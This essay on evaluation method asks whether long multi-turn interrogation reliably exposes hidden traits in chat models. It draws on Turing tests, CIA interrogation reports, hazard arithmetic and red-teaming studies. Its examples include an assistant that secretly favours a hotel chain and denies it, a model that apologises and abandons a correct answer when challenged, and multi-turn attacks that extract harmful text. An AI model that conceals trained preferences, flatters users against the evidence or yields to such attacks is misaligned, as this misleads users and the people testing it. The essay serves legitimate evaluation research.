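# Does longer interrogation reliably expose a model's hidden traits or inconsistencies?

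## What a long interrogation is and what it might expose

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are language models trained to hold a conversation. Developers and outside testers learn much of what they know about a chat model's tendencies by asking it questions. The simplest check sends one message and scores one reply. A long interrogation asks many questions in a single conversation, often basing each question on the previous answer. Testers hope it will reveal false statements, contradictions, a readiness to give way, or habits deliberately trained into the model that a short check would miss.

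The practice rests on the claim that a longer interrogation exposes more. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that play human characters, makes the strongest version of this claim, that systematic interrogation will expose the contradictions in a false identity, however elaborate it is. If that is right, a tester with doubts about a model only needs to keep asking questions. The claim draws on two older sources, and neither supports it as well as one might expect.

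### Turing and the secret police

The word "interrogator", as used here, comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, in which a person types questions to two unseen players, a human and a machine, and has to decide which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Guessing would be right half the time, so the forecast still allowed the interrogator some advantage. Turing gave no figure for longer interrogations.

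The idea that follow-up questions reveal what is behind a first answer comes from another passage of the same paper, where Turing compared the game to a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his specimen dialogue, the witness has written a sonnet that opens with a comparison to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind that comparison. The witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

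Each question builds on an earlier reply, so a machine that only played back a recording would soon fail. This is a good argument for linked questions but a weaker one for long questioning, since the whole dialogue has only four exchanges. The value of asking one's own questions is also uncertain. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, found no significant difference in accuracy between people who questioned a witness and people who only read the transcript.

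The second source is a declassified CIA report from January 1954 on the methods of the AVH, the secret police of communist Hungary. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, the report gives three principles for detecting a fabricated identity: ask logically connected follow-up questions about the details of a life, confront the subject with facts obtained elsewhere, and have the subject recount the same events repeatedly. Kim and colleagues built an automated test on these principles. The three depend on length to different degrees. Linked follow-up questions require a conversation of some length, but an outside fact can expose a false statement in the first minute. Repetition needs two tellings, which could take place in separate conversations.

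A secret police force is also a poor judge of its own accuracy. The title of another CIA document, *Hungarian Political Police Torture Methods* (1951), labelled "unevaluated information", suggests a different reason why prisoners' stories collapsed, namely torture. The CIA's *Soviet Methods of Interrogation* (1954) gives more detail about the MGB, the Soviet security service of the same period. Interrogators compared a prisoner's earlier and later statements and recorded contradictions as possible lies. If a prisoner signed a statement that contained a slip of the tongue, the interrogator would generally refuse to believe it was a mistake and would send the record to the tribunal uncorrected. Where evidence was lacking, the interrogator had to obtain an admission of partial guilt, however trivial. Superiors graded interrogators on the confessions and lists of accomplices they obtained.

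Under those rules, almost any interrogation succeeds if it goes on long enough, and its success is very weak evidence of guilt. A tester who questions a model until something odd turns up, then stops and records it, is following the same rules.

### How a chat model takes part in a conversation

In the basic setup, a chat model keeps nothing in memory between messages. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text request as independent, and Anthropic's instructs developers to send the full conversation history every time. The twentieth question goes in with the nineteen earlier questions and their answers, and the model computes its reply from all of this text. Anthropic is testing an option that stores the conversation on its servers for a few minutes, but the model still works from the whole conversation.

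Everything already said in a conversation becomes material for the next reply, including the interrogator's hints and the model's own mistakes. A new conversation starts without any of it, unless the product has a memory feature that carries notes across. Unlike a police interrogator, a tester can ask the same model the same question a hundred times, each time in a new conversation, or go back to the twelfth question and ask a different one instead. As Anthropic notes, a developer can also write the model's earlier replies, and the model will continue from that invented history.

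Replies also vary by chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same opening question can therefore get different answers in two new conversations. Kim and colleagues measured this by asking artificial characters the same questions about age, work and family again in a new conversation. Characters on the commercial service Character.ai gave matching answers to 55 per cent of the questions, and those from a research system named DeepPersona to 92 per cent. The researchers then had seven of their eight systems always pick the most likely piece of text, which removes this randomness, and shuffled the order of the questions. None of the seven matched on every answer even then, and Kim and colleagues concluded that the order of the questions alone can change the answers.

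So a changed answer has at least two ordinary explanations, chance and the preceding text. A tester has to rule out both before treating the change as a sign of something hidden.

### Terms

Suppose a travel company runs a booking assistant built on a chat model, and a tester suspects that the assistant favours a hotel chain called Corvina. The terms used in the rest of the discussion apply to this example as follows.

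- *Target model*: the model under questioning. Here it is the booking assistant.
- *Interrogator*: the person or model that asks the questions. The tester may type them, or may have a second model write them.
- *Turn*: one message from the interrogator and the target model's reply to it, such as "Which hotel in Lisbon is quietest?" and the answer.
- *Session*: one unbroken conversation, in which the target model has everything said so far before it. Forty turns about a single trip make one session; if the tester closes the window and starts afresh, a second session begins.
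- *Persona*: the character that a model presents. This may be its default manner as a helpful assistant, or a role that the company has written for it, say Marta, a guide with twenty years in Lisbon.
- *Sycophancy*: agreement with the user, or flattery, against the evidence. The assistant names Lisbon as the capital of Portugal, the customer insists on Porto, and the assistant apologises and agrees.
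- *Hidden behaviour*: a tendency that training put into a model and that the model does not admit when asked. The assistant steers customers towards Corvina and, on a direct question, denies having any preference.

How many turns a tester needs depends partly on which of these they are looking for. A contradiction takes at least two statements. One character in the study by Kim and colleagues named a spouse, mentioned that the person of that name had died in 2004, and gave 2018 as the date of the wedding. The contradiction appears only when all three statements are combined. Likewise, a model can give way under pressure only after it has given an answer to retreat from. A hidden behaviour may show in the first reply or may never show.

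### Reveal, give more chances, create

Suppose the tester questions the booking assistant for twenty turns, and at some point the assistant recommends Corvina for no good reason. The length of the session could have contributed to that in three different ways.

The long session may have revealed an existing preference. Perhaps training left the assistant with a preference for Corvina that operates only when a customer has given a city, dates and a budget. For ten turns the customer talks about luggage and trains, and the assistant shows no sign of the preference. On the eleventh the customer mentions a budget, which meets the last condition, and the assistant recommends Corvina. It would have done the same for any other customer who gave those details. A tester who already knew the conditions could have put them all in the first message and got the recommendation immediately, so the long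 session was useful for finding the conditions but wouldn't be needed again.

A longer interrogation may also have exposed a trait only because it gave the tester more chances. Suppose the assistant recommends Corvina at random in one reply out of twenty, whatever came before. A tester who asks one question then has a 5 per cent chance of seeing the habit. With twenty questions, the chance of seeing it at least once is 64 per cent, because the probability of twenty misses in a row is 0.95 to the power of twenty, or about 36 per cent. Twenty separate sessions of one question each would work equally well, so asking the questions within one conversation makes no difference.

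The third possibility is that the session created what the tester saw. In this case the assistant starts with no preference, but the tester is convinced that it favours Corvina. The tester asks why it likes Corvina so much, has it compare Corvina with every rival, and then asks what the company earns from the arrangement. By the fifteenth turn, the name appears throughout the text from which the model computes its replies, and the model has become likely to recommend Corvina. It may also have become likely to confess to a secret deal that does not exist. This is an *induced trait*, meaning behaviour that the conversation brought about and that the model would not show otherwise. It can still matter, since a real customer might talk to the assistant in much the same way. But it isn't evidence of how the assistant treats customers who have never heard of Corvina, or of what its developers trained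 into it.

The three transcripts could end in the same sentence on the same turn, and reading them more closely will often not show which is which. The tester then has to run other sessions for comparison, including one that gives all the customer's details in a single message, twenty that ask one question each, and one that is just as long but never mentions the chain. A long session may also both expose a real habit and exaggerate it. For example, an assistant that favours Corvina in one reply out of twenty might do so much more often once its first recommendation is part of the session.

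### What "reliably" demands

To call an interrogation method reliable, a tester has to know how often it finds a trait in models that have it, how often it reports the trait in models that lack it, and whether a second run gives the same result.

Testers tend to report how often an interrogation catches a trait and neglect how often it raises a false alarm, although longer interrogations increase both. If a scoring rule wrongly marks one innocent reply in a hundred as suspicious, it will mark at least one reply in about 40 per cent of fifty-turn sessions with models that lack the trait. If one model in ten has the trait and the long interrogation catches 90 per cent of those, then out of a hundred models the tester would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about thirty-six. To measure the false-alarm rate, the tester has to put a *control model*, one known to lack the trait, through the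 same questioning.

Real people are also marked as inconsistent in such interrogations. Kim and colleagues gave 63 volunteers, answering as themselves, the same fifty-turn interview as their artificial characters. The automated scorer marked about 6 per cent of the volunteers' replies as contradicting something earlier, or roughly three in a full session. When the interviewer repeated the opening questions, some volunteers said they had already answered, and the scorer counted that as inconsistency. If one contradiction were enough to show that an identity was fabricated, many of these people would count as fabricated. Comparing the rates of contradiction, as Kim and colleagues did between humans and models, avoids this problem.

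Repeating sessions matters because the result of any single session depends partly on chance. In the example where the assistant favours Corvina in one reply out of twenty, two testers who each ran a single twenty-question session would reach opposite verdicts 46 per cent of the time, even though neither had made a mistake.

### Minutes, turns and text

"Longer" can refer to time, the number of turns or the amount of text, and an interrogation can easily be long by one measure and short by another. Turing counted minutes, while Kim and colleagues counted turns. In the five-minute games that Rathi and colleagues ran, the software delayed each of the model's messages in proportion to its length, to imitate human response times, so the number of turns in a game depended partly on that delay.

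Much of the pressure on a prisoner came from exhaustion. The CIA described Soviet interrogations that began at nine or ten in the evening and went on until three or four in the morning or later, with prisoners woken at six. A chat model does not get tired. If the tester waits a week before sending the next question with the same history, the model computes its reply from the same text as it would have a minute later, provided the company has not changed the model since. Time can still affect a human interrogator, who may think of better questions or lose patience.

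Testers also need to count turns and text separately, because forty brief exchanges may contain fewer words than one message with a long contract pasted into it. If a large amount of text is what changes a model's behaviour, the contract should produce the change on the first turn, but if the cause is being contradicted thirty times, only the contradictions will produce it. A tester who reports an hour of questioning but gives neither count has left out information another tester would need to repeat the session.

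## Choosing between one long conversation and many short ones

A tester who has fifty turns with the booking assistant could use them in one session of fifty turns, ten sessions of five, or fifty sessions of one. The best choice depends on how the chance of seeing the trait changes as a session goes on. Testers rarely know this in advance, but they can work out what to look for with some arithmetic and measure it with a few comparisons.

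### The chance per turn

Before asking the first question, the tester has to set a rule for what counts as seeing the trait. For example, the rule could be that the assistant recommends Corvina even though another hotel is cheaper, better rated, and meets the customer's request. *Exposure* is the first turn in a session at which the trait is visible under that rule.

The *per-turn chance*, written h, is the probability of exposure on a given turn if there has been none earlier in the session. Statisticians call this a hazard. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies it to conversations in which a questioner tries to talk a model out of a correct answer. If a tester starts a hundred sessions and ten show the trait on the first turn, the per-turn chance on that turn is 10 per cent. If nine of the remaining ninety show it on the second turn, the chance is again 10 per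 cent, even though fewer sessions showed it.

The *exposure curve* gives the share of sessions in which exposure has happened by turn 1, 2, 3 and so on. In this example it starts at 10 per cent and reaches 19 per cent at the second turn. To calculate it from the per-turn chances, one works out the share of sessions that are still clean. A session gets through the first turn with probability 1 − h(1), then through the second with probability 1 − h(2), and so on, so the exposure curve at turn n is

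E(n) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

If the chance has the same value h on every turn, this becomes 1 − (1 − h)^n.

The exposure curve can never fall, and it rises with the number of turns even if the conversation has no effect on the model. A rising curve is therefore not evidence that long sessions affect the model. The curve also flattens even if h stays constant, because fewer sessions are left that have not yet been exposed. With h at 2 per cent, the first ten turns expose 18 per cent of all sessions, while turns 41 to 50 expose only 8 per cent.

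### Fifty turns, spent differently

The table shows the chance of at least one exposure in fifty turns, for three ways in which the per-turn chance might behave.

| Per-turn chance | One session of 50 | Ten sessions of 5 | Fifty sessions of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 2% on every turn | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| (b) 5% on every turn, but only in 30% of sessions | 28% | 50% | 53% |
| (c) Zero for 20 turns, then 5% | 79% | 0% | 0% |

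Case (a) is like the assistant that recommends Corvina at random in one reply out of twenty, so it doesn't matter when the tester starts a new conversation. The probability that fifty turns show no sign of the trait is 0.98^50, however the tester divides them into conversations.

Case (b) could arise if the assistant's opening reply sets the pattern for the rest. In 30 per cent of sessions it starts by naming individual hotels, and each reply then has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly recommending Corvina. In the other 70 per cent it starts with districts of the city and never names any hotels. A single fifty-turn session exposes the error with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.95^50), or 28 per cent, and adding turns cannot raise this above 30 per cent. A five-turn session exposes it only 6.8 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten such sessions does so is 1 − (1 − 0.068)^10, or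 about 50 per cent, because each session has a new opening reply.

This works only if each session is a new draw. If 30 per cent of *models* have the habit and the tester is questioning a single model, every new session tests that same model, and short sessions lose their advantage.

Some evidence suggests that sessions diverge early. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit of product recommendations from AI systems that search the web, ran ten buying conversations fifteen times each. The overlap between the websites retrieved in different runs fell from 0.39 on the first turn to 0.09 on the fourth, where 1 means identical sets. Part of this divergence came from the buyer's side of the dialogue, which also varied. Still, a tester who runs one long session sees only one of many conversations that could have followed from the same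 opening.

In case (c), the assistant might start pushing Corvina only after the customer has turned down a long list of alternatives. The five-turn sessions all end before that point, but the long session has thirty useful turns and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^30, or 79 per cent.

One long session works better than the same number of turns split into short ones only if earlier turns in a session raise the chance of exposure on later ones. If the chance per turn is constant, splitting makes no difference, and if it falls, short sessions work better. In *Mean-performance of sharp restart I*, Eliazar and Reuveni (2020) prove a general result of this kind for any task that takes a random time to finish, such as a computer search. They compare the average finishing time with and without restarts at a fixed interval. Restarts leave the average unchanged for every interval only when the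 chance of finishing is constant over time. If the standard deviation of the finishing times is larger than their mean, some restart interval shortens the average, and if it is smaller, some interval lengthens it. In case (c), exposure takes 40 turns on average with a standard deviation of about 19, so some intervals must lengthen the average, including restarting every five turns.

For the same task, making sessions longer can help over one range of lengths and hurt over another. Suppose cases (b) and (c) both apply, so that only 30 per cent of sessions can show the trait, and those only after twenty turns. With a budget of 500 turns, a single session exposes the trait 30 per cent of the time, a hundred five-turn sessions never do, and ten fifty-turn sessions do 93 per cent of the time. I suspect several fairly long sessions are a sensible default for a tester who knows nothing about the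 shape of the curve.

Unequal chances also make it risky to extrapolate from an average. Suppose half the questions on a long test trigger the trait 10 per cent of the time and the other half 0.1 per cent. The average is about 5 per cent, from which the formula predicts that fifty tries will expose the trait on 93 per cent of the questions. The true figure is 52 per cent, because fifty tries almost always succeed on the easy half and almost never on the hard half. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in repeated independent attempts to get forbidden answers from leading models. For each prompt, the chance of continued failure fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. For most models, however, the average across all prompts fell much more slowly, because a few prompts had tiny chances of success.

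### Matched budgets

A *matched budget* gives long and short questioning the same total number of turns. Without it, a tester who compares a single-turn test (one message in a fresh session, one scored reply) with a fifty-turn session is comparing one chance with fifty. In case (a) the results would be 2 per cent and 64 per cent, and the difference would come entirely from the extra chances, not from the length of the conversation. Both arms also need the same exposure rule and a control model.

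One fifty-turn session has as many turns as ten five-turn sessions but involves about eight times as much input text, because the input at each turn includes the whole conversation so far. This assumes that each turn adds the same amount of text.

Researchers have compared one long conversation with many short ones on tasks other than interrogation, with mixed results. *SpecMind* (2026) had a model write postconditions, which are statements of what must be true after a piece of code has run. With up to four attempts, the model reached 93.7 per cent correctness when it refined its answer within one conversation, against 79.2 per cent when the attempts were independent. Earlier attempts evidently made later ones more likely to succeed. The result does not show whether later questions in an interrogation benefit from earlier ones in the same way.

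*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), a study of how to evaluate how engaging a chatbot is, found that continuing existing conversations worked better than adding new ones when both used the same number of calls to an automated scorer (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000). But the researchers used the same data to choose the best way of continuing at each budget and to score it. In a broader set of eleven experiments, going to three turns gained 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7, so there may be no real gain.

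### Google DeepMind's comparison of fixed and adaptive questions

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, a Google DeepMind study by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), is closer to interrogation. The researchers tried to make five fairly small open models misbehave in conversation. The three tasks were to get a model to withdraw a correct answer, to violate a preference the user had stated earlier (such as a dietary restriction), and to produce harmful text.

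They compared fixed test sets, whose questions stay the same whatever the target model answers, with adaptive questioning. For the adaptive questioning, they trained a second, smaller model as the interrogator. It wrote a message, the target model replied, and an automated rule rewarded the interrogator if the reply showed the behaviour being tested. Over a few thousand such queries, training made the interrogator more likely to write the kinds of message that had been rewarded. On average, the trained interrogators got the target model to withdraw an answer 45 per cent of the time, violate a preference 19 per cent of the time, and produce harmful text 77 per cent of the time.

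On the first task, the fixed questions never succeeded against three of the five models. They succeeded 1 per cent of the time against a fourth and 21 per cent against the oldest. On the preference task, they averaged 25 per cent, compared with 19 for the adaptive method, although the fixed set had only twenty questions. There was no fixed set for harmful text, but an interrogator given the instructions but not the training succeeded less than 7 per cent of the time against every model.

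A few thousand queries is a lot for one behaviour in one model. An alternative that learned from existing conversations needed ten to a hundred times as much data and succeeded less often, though a tester could reuse that data to test for many behaviours.

None of this yet says anything about length. Huang and colleagues trained separate interrogators to write one message or two, and the headline averages take whichever did better against each target model. Separating them gives a different picture:

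| Task | One message | Two messages |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a correct answer | 42% | 39% |
| Violate a stated preference | 15% | 19% |
| Produce harmful text | 77% | 35% |

The extra turn helped on one task, made little difference on another and more than halved success on a third. In a further test on one target model, Huang and colleagues increased the number of messages from one to two to three, and success fell each time. The budgets favoured the longer versions, which sent more messages for each conversation they trained on.

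Second messages may still be useful. The researchers suggest that a longer conversation makes it harder to work out which message earned the reward, and that the interrogator starts with a preference for direct approaches. Both are problems in training the interrogator, and a skilled person may not have them. The two-message version also found failures that the other version missed. In one of its conversations, the target model correctly named Novak Djokovic as the 2021 Australian Open champion and stood by this when challenged. After a second, angrier challenge, it apologised and said Alexander Zverev had won.

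The study does show that an interrogator can adapt across sessions. Against one target model, thousands of queries converged on a single type of message, roughly "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake," which produced the result with almost no conversation history. A tester can also carry lessons from one session to the next, so needing to learn from the answers is not by itself a reason to keep one session going. The session has to be long only if the result depends on the *target model* having the earlier turns in its context.

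### Sessions that stop at success

Testers usually end a session once they have found what they were looking for, which distorts any later comparison of averages by conversation length. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran 7,525 attacks in which one model gradually steered another towards forbidden content, with a limit of eight turns per attack. Failed attacks ran to the limit by design, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. A program that predicted the outcome from the shape of the conversation scored 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but it did so mostly by detecting length. When they kept only conversations that reached six turns and cut them all to that point, the score dropped to between 0.65 and 0.70.

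Among those attacks, short conversations nearly always succeed and eight-turn conversations nearly always fail, but only because of the stopping rule. The pattern is not evidence that long questioning makes models safer.

The average turn of exposure is just as misleading, because it depends on when the tester stops. If the chance of exposure is a constant 2 per cent per turn, exposure takes 50 turns on average for a tester who never stops early. A tester who stops at 50 turns and averages only the successful sessions will report about 21, and one who stops at 20 will report about 10 for the same model.

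The remedy is to count the clean sessions too. At each turn, the tester divides the number of new exposures by the number of sessions that were still running and clean, then builds the exposure curve from those per-turn chances. A session that reaches the limit without exposure is *censored*, meaning that exposure might still have happened later. Li, Krishnan and Padman treat their conversations this way with a limit of eight rounds, and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does the same with a limit of twenty steps.

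These per-turn figures are more informative than the curve itself. If sessions have different but constant chances, the measured chance always falls over time because the more susceptible sessions drop out first. In case (b) it falls from 1.5 per cent on the first turn to about 0.7 per cent on the twentieth, though nothing changes within any session. So if the measured chance rises, something must have changed during the sessions. The growing history may be responsible, or the tester may simply have saved the most pointed questions for last.

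Even careful counts from records of ordinary conversations can't settle this. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) points out that longer conversations also differ from shorter ones in how difficult the task is and how the user behaves.

### Replaying the last questions in a fresh session

The replay test separates the effect of the conversation history from that of the question. Suppose the assistant recommends Corvina on turn 40. The tester sends the fortieth question many times on its own, each time in a fresh session, and many times after the original 39 turns. If Corvina comes up equally often in both cases, the history had no effect. If it comes up more often after the history, the earlier turns made the recommendation more likely, but the comparison doesn't show whether they revealed a preference or created one.

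A question asked in a fresh session has to make sense without the earlier conversation. A follow-up like "And the second one?" doesn't, so the tester must replay the last few questions together or write the missing facts into the message. A fresh session also means deleting the history. Telling the model to ignore the history is a different treatment, and *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tests the two separately.

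*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that replaying a question in a fresh session removes the model's earlier replies, but also shortens the text and moves the question to a different position. The result is therefore the combined effect of all three changes. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* proposes an intermediate version that keeps the user's messages and drops the model's replies.

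In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as coding and arithmetic, where the user reveals the details over several turns. They replayed the user's messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". On a sample of 264 conversations, this raised the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word to match the length of the original reply, the gain was 0.068, so the improvement came almost entirely from removing what the model had written rather than from shortening the replies. On pass-or-fail tasks, over a larger set of conversations, the replacement turned about half of the failures into passes and 15 per cent of the passes into failures.

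*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard test for this comparison. It takes a request from an existing single-turn test and places up to seven related requests before it, each with a reply that GPT-4 wrote. The last request can be answered without the earlier ones. The model under test answers it at the end of the conversation and on its own, and a judge model picks the better answer. A score of 50 per cent means the conversation made no difference to quality.

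For nine of the ten models, the in-conversation answer beat the model's own single-turn answer less than half the time. The rate was 40.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat, 47.6 for GPT-5.2 and 34.0, the lowest, for the open model Olmo 3.1 32B. The exception was Qwen 3 8B, at 53.2. Comparing a model's answers with each other is a more sensitive test than comparing them with a fixed baseline. GPT-4.1 beat a fixed set of GPT-4 answers 82.5 per cent of the time in conversation and 83.4 per cent in a single turn, which suggests hardly any effect, but its in-conversation answers beat its own single-turn answers only 42.0 per cent of the time.

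TurnWise measures the quality of answers, so it is only indirect evidence about traits. It does show that a few harmless turns on a related topic can change a model's answer to a question that doesn't depend on them. GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies, so TurnWise can't show what happens when a model builds on its own words. Training can also reduce the drop in quality. Adding 10,000 multi-turn training examples raised the score of an early version of Olmo 3 7B from 30.1 to 42.9. A tester could keep the design but replace the quality judge with a rule for deciding whether an answer exposes the trait.

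In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) ran a replay test on an actual interrogation. They questioned ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini about their past and their fears, in some sessions as a therapist would, and counted themes such as punishment, shame and fear of replacement in the answers. Of 200 sessions, half kept the full history and half put each question in a fresh context. The first answers averaged 2.33 themes in both halves, as expected, since there was no history yet. Over whole sessions, the difference between the halves was small and statistically unclear.

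The number of themes rose by 0.044 with each successive question when the model kept the conversation history, but fell by 0.037 when it didn't, so the later questions drew out fewer themes on their own. The history therefore added about 0.081 themes per question, nearly twice the rise measured in the continuous sessions. Much of what the therapist heard was available from the start, and the conversation amplified it. But a fresh context removes only the history and leaves any suggestion in the question itself, and Khadangi and colleagues found that therapy framing raised the number of themes more than keeping the history did.

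### What finding nothing supports

Suppose the tester runs sixty independent sessions and Corvina never gets an undeserved recommendation. If the true rate were 5 per cent of sessions, the probability of sixty clean sessions would be 0.95^60, or a little under 5 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the result therefore rules out only rates above about 5 per cent. When every session is clean, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of sessions, so lowering it to 1 per cent takes 300 sessions and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000. At a company with 100,000 sessions a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean a hundred undeserved recommendations a day.

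Sixty clean *turns* in one session support much less. In case (b), a sixty-turn session is clean 71 per cent of the time, usually because the trait could never appear in that session. The calculation requires independent sessions, and its limit applies only to sessions like those the tester ran. Sixty clean five-turn sessions provide no evidence about turn 21, where the problem starts in case (c).

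The limit also holds only if the scoring rule detects every exposure. If it misses half of them, sixty sessions with no detected exposures are compatible with a true rate of about 10 per cent.

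## Whether more time helps people tell a machine from a person

The Turing test is a simple way to check whether longer questioning exposes more, because the experimenters know which witness is the machine and can count how often interrogators identify it correctly. But the score depends on human judgement, and people can see the evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. Extra time might therefore fail to help either because the machine's answers contain no useful evidence, or because the interrogator misses or misinterprets it.

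Researchers have run these tests with time limits ranging from two minutes to no limit. Interrogators did worse than chance in some tests and made almost no mistakes in others, but the time allowed explains little of that difference.

### Two-party and three-party tests

In a two-party test, the interrogator exchanges text messages with one witness and says whether it is a person or a machine. A three-party test, Turing's original imitation game, has one human witness and one machine witness.

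*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) explains that the three-party version is usually harder for the machine. The interrogator can compare the machine with a real person instead of a mental picture of one, and knows that exactly one witness is a machine. In a two-party test, an interrogator who always answers "human" is wrong about every machine, so a machine's score depends partly on how suspicious interrogators are to begin with.

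In a three-party test, a machine's *win rate* is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human, and the interrogators' accuracy is the share in which they pick the actual human. Guessing would put both at 50 per cent, so a win rate above that means interrogators did worse than guessing. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators are not significantly better than chance at identifying it. Interrogators who paid no attention would also score around 50 per cent, so the experimenters included ELIZA, a rule-based 1960s chatbot that an attentive person should usually catch.

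The format also affects how long an interrogator can question each witness. In a five-minute game with two witnesses, the interrogator has roughly two and a half minutes for each, or a little more if they type to one while waiting for the other.

### From five minutes to fifteen

Jones and Bergen first ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The machines were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had a persona prompt, a written instruction to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

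With that prompt, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games and LLaMa in 56 per cent. They picked ELIZA in 23 per cent. The conversations were short, with a median of eight messages, or about four turns with each witness.

Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 new people from Prolific to find out whether five minutes was too short. These games lasted fifteen minutes, and nobody could finish early. The median rose to 22 messages per conversation, or eleven turns. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it with the same persona prompt.

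The fairest comparison leaves out the undergraduates, since only Prolific participants played the longer games:

| Machine witness | Win rate, five minutes | Win rate, fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 64.7% of 139 games | 55.6% of 151 games |
| ELIZA | 27.4% of 73 games | 16.8% of 95 games |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 75.5% of 147 games | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59.3% of 150 games |

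Only LLaMa and ELIZA appear in both columns. LLaMa's win rate was 9 points lower in the longer games and ELIZA's was 11 points lower. If time had no effect, chance would produce a difference as large as either of these about one time in ten. The combined evidence is stronger because both differences go in the same direction, and chance would produce a combined result this strong only about 3 per cent of the time. This calculation slightly overstates the evidence because it treats every game as independent, although each interrogator played several.

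Interrogators in the longer games probably did better, but the extra time may not be the reason. Jones and Bergen did not randomly assign people to a time limit. The fifteen-minute games came later, when people may have had more experience with chatbots, and each interrogator played only two games instead of four. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) point out in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that accuracy in the five-minute experiment fell as people played more rounds, so a group that played half as many might have scored higher even without extra time.

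Even if the extra ten minutes caused all of the improvement, people still couldn't identify LLaMa. Their accuracy rose from 35 to 44 per cent, which is no better than chance. The extra time may only have weakened their mistaken impression that LLaMa was the human. GPT-5's win rate of 59 per cent was only just significantly above chance. It was well below GPT-4.5's 75.5 per cent, but both the model and the time limit had changed, so the drop can't be attributed to either one.

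Jones and Bergen also looked for a relationship between game length and accuracy within each experiment. In the five-minute games, where interrogators could give a verdict early, they were slightly more accurate in longer games overall, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Interrogators did better in longer games against LLaMa but worse in longer games against ELIZA. In the fifteen-minute games, the number of messages had no detectable relationship with accuracy for any of the machines.

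### A test without a time limit

In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026), interrogators could take as long as they liked, and they identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. They took a median of about twelve minutes. The three-party games were held at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with the interrogator and the human witness in separate rooms, and each person played only once. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to pose as a student at the university.

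Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers have reported machines passing. A limit can push interrogators towards simpler questions, and a machine can use up the time by writing long replies. But the fifteen-minute games are evidence that time limits aren't the full explanation, because people still couldn't identify LLaMa or GPT-5 even though they had more time than the typical interrogator in Canterbury took.

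GPT-4-Turbo also had a less convincing persona. Its instructions asked for frequent grammatical errors but also for formal language, whereas the San Diego persona used slang. Excessive formality was one of the common reasons people gave Rathi and colleagues for judging a witness to be a machine. The instructions also told GPT-4-Turbo to pause before answering, as a person would. A chat model can't delay its replies just by writing text, so unless software added the pause, the speed of the replies could have revealed that it was a machine. In San Diego, software delayed the messages.

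Interrogators usually identified a weakly disguised model even with a five-minute limit. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, they identified GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4-Turbo, in 79 per cent of games when it had no persona prompt. The difference in time may explain some of the gap between 79 and 97 per cent, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to say how much.

Accuracy doesn't rise consistently with time across other studies either. Temtsin and colleagues describe *Human or Not?*, a popular online game with two-minute chats in which players recognised the machines about 60 per cent of the time, and a seven-minute test in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. The Canterbury result, at twelve minutes, was higher still at 97 per cent, but accuracy in the fifteen-minute games was only 41 per cent for GPT-5 and 44 for LLaMa.

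### When the interrogator decides when to stop

In their own experiment, Temtsin and colleagues found that the duration of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right, but this result comes mostly from a task other than recognising a machine. The analysis combined the 37 games against GPT-4-Turbo with 37 benchmark games in which the interrogator had to tell a man pretending to be a woman from a real woman, as in the game with which Turing introduced his test. Interrogators gave 22 wrong answers, 21 of them in the benchmark games. With only one wrong answer in the games against the machine, the analysis could show little about whether more time helps people recognise one.

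A larger experiment of the same kind would have a deeper problem, because people stop when they feel sure. Suppose each pair of replies gives an interrogator a hint that points to the right witness 60 per cent of the time. An interrogator who decides after one hint will be right in 60 per cent of games. One who continues until the hints for one witness outnumber those for the other by five will be right in 88 per cent.

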